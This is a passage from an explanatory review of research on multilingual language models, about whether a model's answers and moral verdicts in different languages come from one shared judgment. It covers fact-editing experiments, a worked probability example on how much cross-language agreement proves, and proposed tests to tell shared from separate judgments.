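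The attention-head results are also difficult to interpret. SFT greatly increased the overlap between the heads that matter most for different languages, from 25% to 90% for German and French, and the pooled reward increased it less. If shared heads produced consistent answers, SFT should have raised consistency the most, yet it didn't make OLMo 2 more consistent. Von Rad and colleagues call these measurements correlational because they did not switch off or change any of the heads or neurons.

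### Four combinations of judgment and answer

A model's answers in two languages may match or differ, whether the languages draw on one shared judgment or on separate ones. The best evidence on whether the judgment is shared comes from editing facts inside a model. For each language, Ifergan and colleagues took 500 facts that the model knew, replaced the correct answers with false ones in that language, and checked whether the false answers also appeared in other languages.

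| | Same answers | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared judgment** | Mistral 7B, languages with the same script: many edits carry over | OLMo 2 7B: "London" ranks high inside the model, but "Londres" does not |
| **Separate judgments** | BLOOM 7B, languages with different scripts: many facts in common, few edits carry over | Qwen 7B: what it knows in Chinese is largely distinct from what it knows in English |

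In Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English, 37.6% of edits carried over between languages with the same script. For those facts, the languages very probably shared something that determined the answer.

The London example is consistent with the model making the same judgment across languages and giving different answers, but the lens provides only observational evidence. Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because adding their translation vector recovered many such answers in Llama 3.2.

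Of the facts BLOOM got right in one language, it also got 36% right on average in a language with a different script, but only 8.4% of edits carried over. Its answers therefore often agreed across languages without relying on one shared copy of the fact that an edit could change. The comparison is rough because the editing methods change only certain middle layers and may have missed a shared copy stored in other layers.

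The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues also suggests that a model's answers in two languages can agree even when they draw on separate sources. About a third of the facts that the model got right in both English and Persian depended on Persian text about the same subjects.

Qwen 7B, from 2023, judges separately in each language and gives different answers, although for facts this mostly means that it answers correctly in one language and fails in the other. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared the 50 most active neurons for a fact in each language and found both shared and language-specific patterns, sometimes for the same fact. How much the languages share therefore depends on the fact.

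These examples all concern facts. No study described here has shown any of the four combinations for moral or political verdicts, because none has edited such a verdict or copied its hidden state between languages. Ivanova's work on refusals comes closest to showing a shared judgment with different answers across languages.

### How much agreement is worth as evidence

Without interventions, a researcher has only the verdicts. An invented example shows how little they can prove. A model judges dilemmas as "acceptable" or "wrong" in English and Hindi, and there are two hypotheses:

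- **Shared:** the model has one verdict per dilemma and reports it correctly 90% of the time in each language. The two languages agree when both reports are correct or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of dilemmas.
- **Separate:** the model has a separate verdict in each language, but both lean towards "wrong" and give that verdict 80% of the time. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

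Suppose that the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the languages agree on eight dilemmas out of ten. The odds in favour of a shared verdict are then

(0.82 / 0.68)⁸ × (0.18 / 0.32)² ≈ 1.4

which is a probability of about 59%. Ten agreements out of ten raise it to about 87%, and seven out of ten lower it to about 40%. With the 82% agreement that a shared verdict predicts, it would take about 60 dilemmas to reach 95%.

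The calculation assumes that errors in reporting a shared verdict in one language are independent of those in the other, that separate verdicts are independent apart from the common lean, and that the dilemmas are independent of one another. Real questionnaires often violate the last assumption. If the ten dilemmas were really five, each asked in two similar versions, ten agreements would count as five, and the probability would be 72% instead of 87%.

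The size of the common lean matters even more. If separate verdicts each favor the same side on 90% of dilemmas, they also agree on 82% of them, and no number of dilemmas can separate the hypotheses. The 82% agreement that Farid and colleagues found between Chinese and English verdicts on a Chinese dataset therefore fits either hypothesis.

Consistency training weakens the evidence further because it rewards the agreement that the researcher wants to interpret. If training raised the agreement between separate verdicts from 68% to 80%, ten agreements out of ten would raise the probability of a shared verdict from 50% to only about 56%.

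Agreement on kinds of questions the model wasn't trained on would be more informative, since training would be less able to produce it directly, but the results are mixed. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on a single exam subject, RankC rose by about 11 points in other subjects of the same exam. Qi, Wang and colleagues found that training on factual sentences hardly affected consistency on a multiple-choice exam, while training on a different multiple-choice test raised it by 4 to 7 points. Much of the gain that carries over therefore seems to depend on the question format.

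### Observations that distinguish the hypotheses better

**Repeated sampling.** If the misreports in the first hypothesis are random from one run to the next, taking the most common of nine answers in each language raises agreement from 82% to over 99%. If the model instead has a fixed verdict in each language, agreement stays at 68%. Disagreement that shrinks with repeated sampling is therefore evidence against lasting differences between the languages, and the ensembling test relies on the same idea. Shrinking disagreement doesn't rule out separate verdicts that happen to match. A shared verdict that the model misreports every time would also look like a lasting difference.

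If separate verdicts were equally likely to go either way on each dilemma, they would agree half the time. Eight agreements out of ten would then raise the probability of a shared verdict to 87% instead of 59%, and ten out of ten would raise it to 99%. A researcher can approximate this by balancing the dilemmas so that a model inclined to say "wrong" is right half the time. Pairing each English verdict with the Hindi verdict on a different dilemma shows how much agreement comes from the model's general lean toward one verdict.

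Balancing does not remove agreement about particular cases. English and Hindi texts both condemn murder, so a model could learn that verdict separately from each language. Unusual dilemmas make a better test, because the texts of the two languages give little guidance on them or disagree. Shared mistakes on questions of fact are useful for a similar reason, since the truth can't explain them, but the first version of PolyFact shows that a popular wrong answer can explain them.

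A successful swap of hidden states is stronger evidence than agreement, but it does not prove that two languages share a stored judgment. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used translated sentences to fit a rotation that aligns the hidden states of an English model with those of a German one. Each model had learned from only one language, and the two shared no parameters. When the researchers copied a rotated English state into the German model during a question about a capital city, the German model switched to the English model's answer in most cases.

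The two models could not have shared a store of facts, yet one could use the other's state. Inside a single multilingual model, copying often works without a rotation, as when Ravisankar and colleagues used English states to correct Italian answers. This shows that the languages share a format, which two separately trained models don't. The model could still have learned and stored each language's answers separately in that format.

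To test more directly how a model stores its judgments, a researcher could train it in English to reverse its verdict on one dilemma, then ask about the same dilemma in Hindi. The test would need two controls. The first is other dilemmas, whose verdicts should stay the same, since the training might have made the model more lenient in general. The second is a reworded English version of the original dilemma. If the new verdict doesn't carry over to the rewording, its absence in Hindi wouldn't show whether the languages share a judgment.
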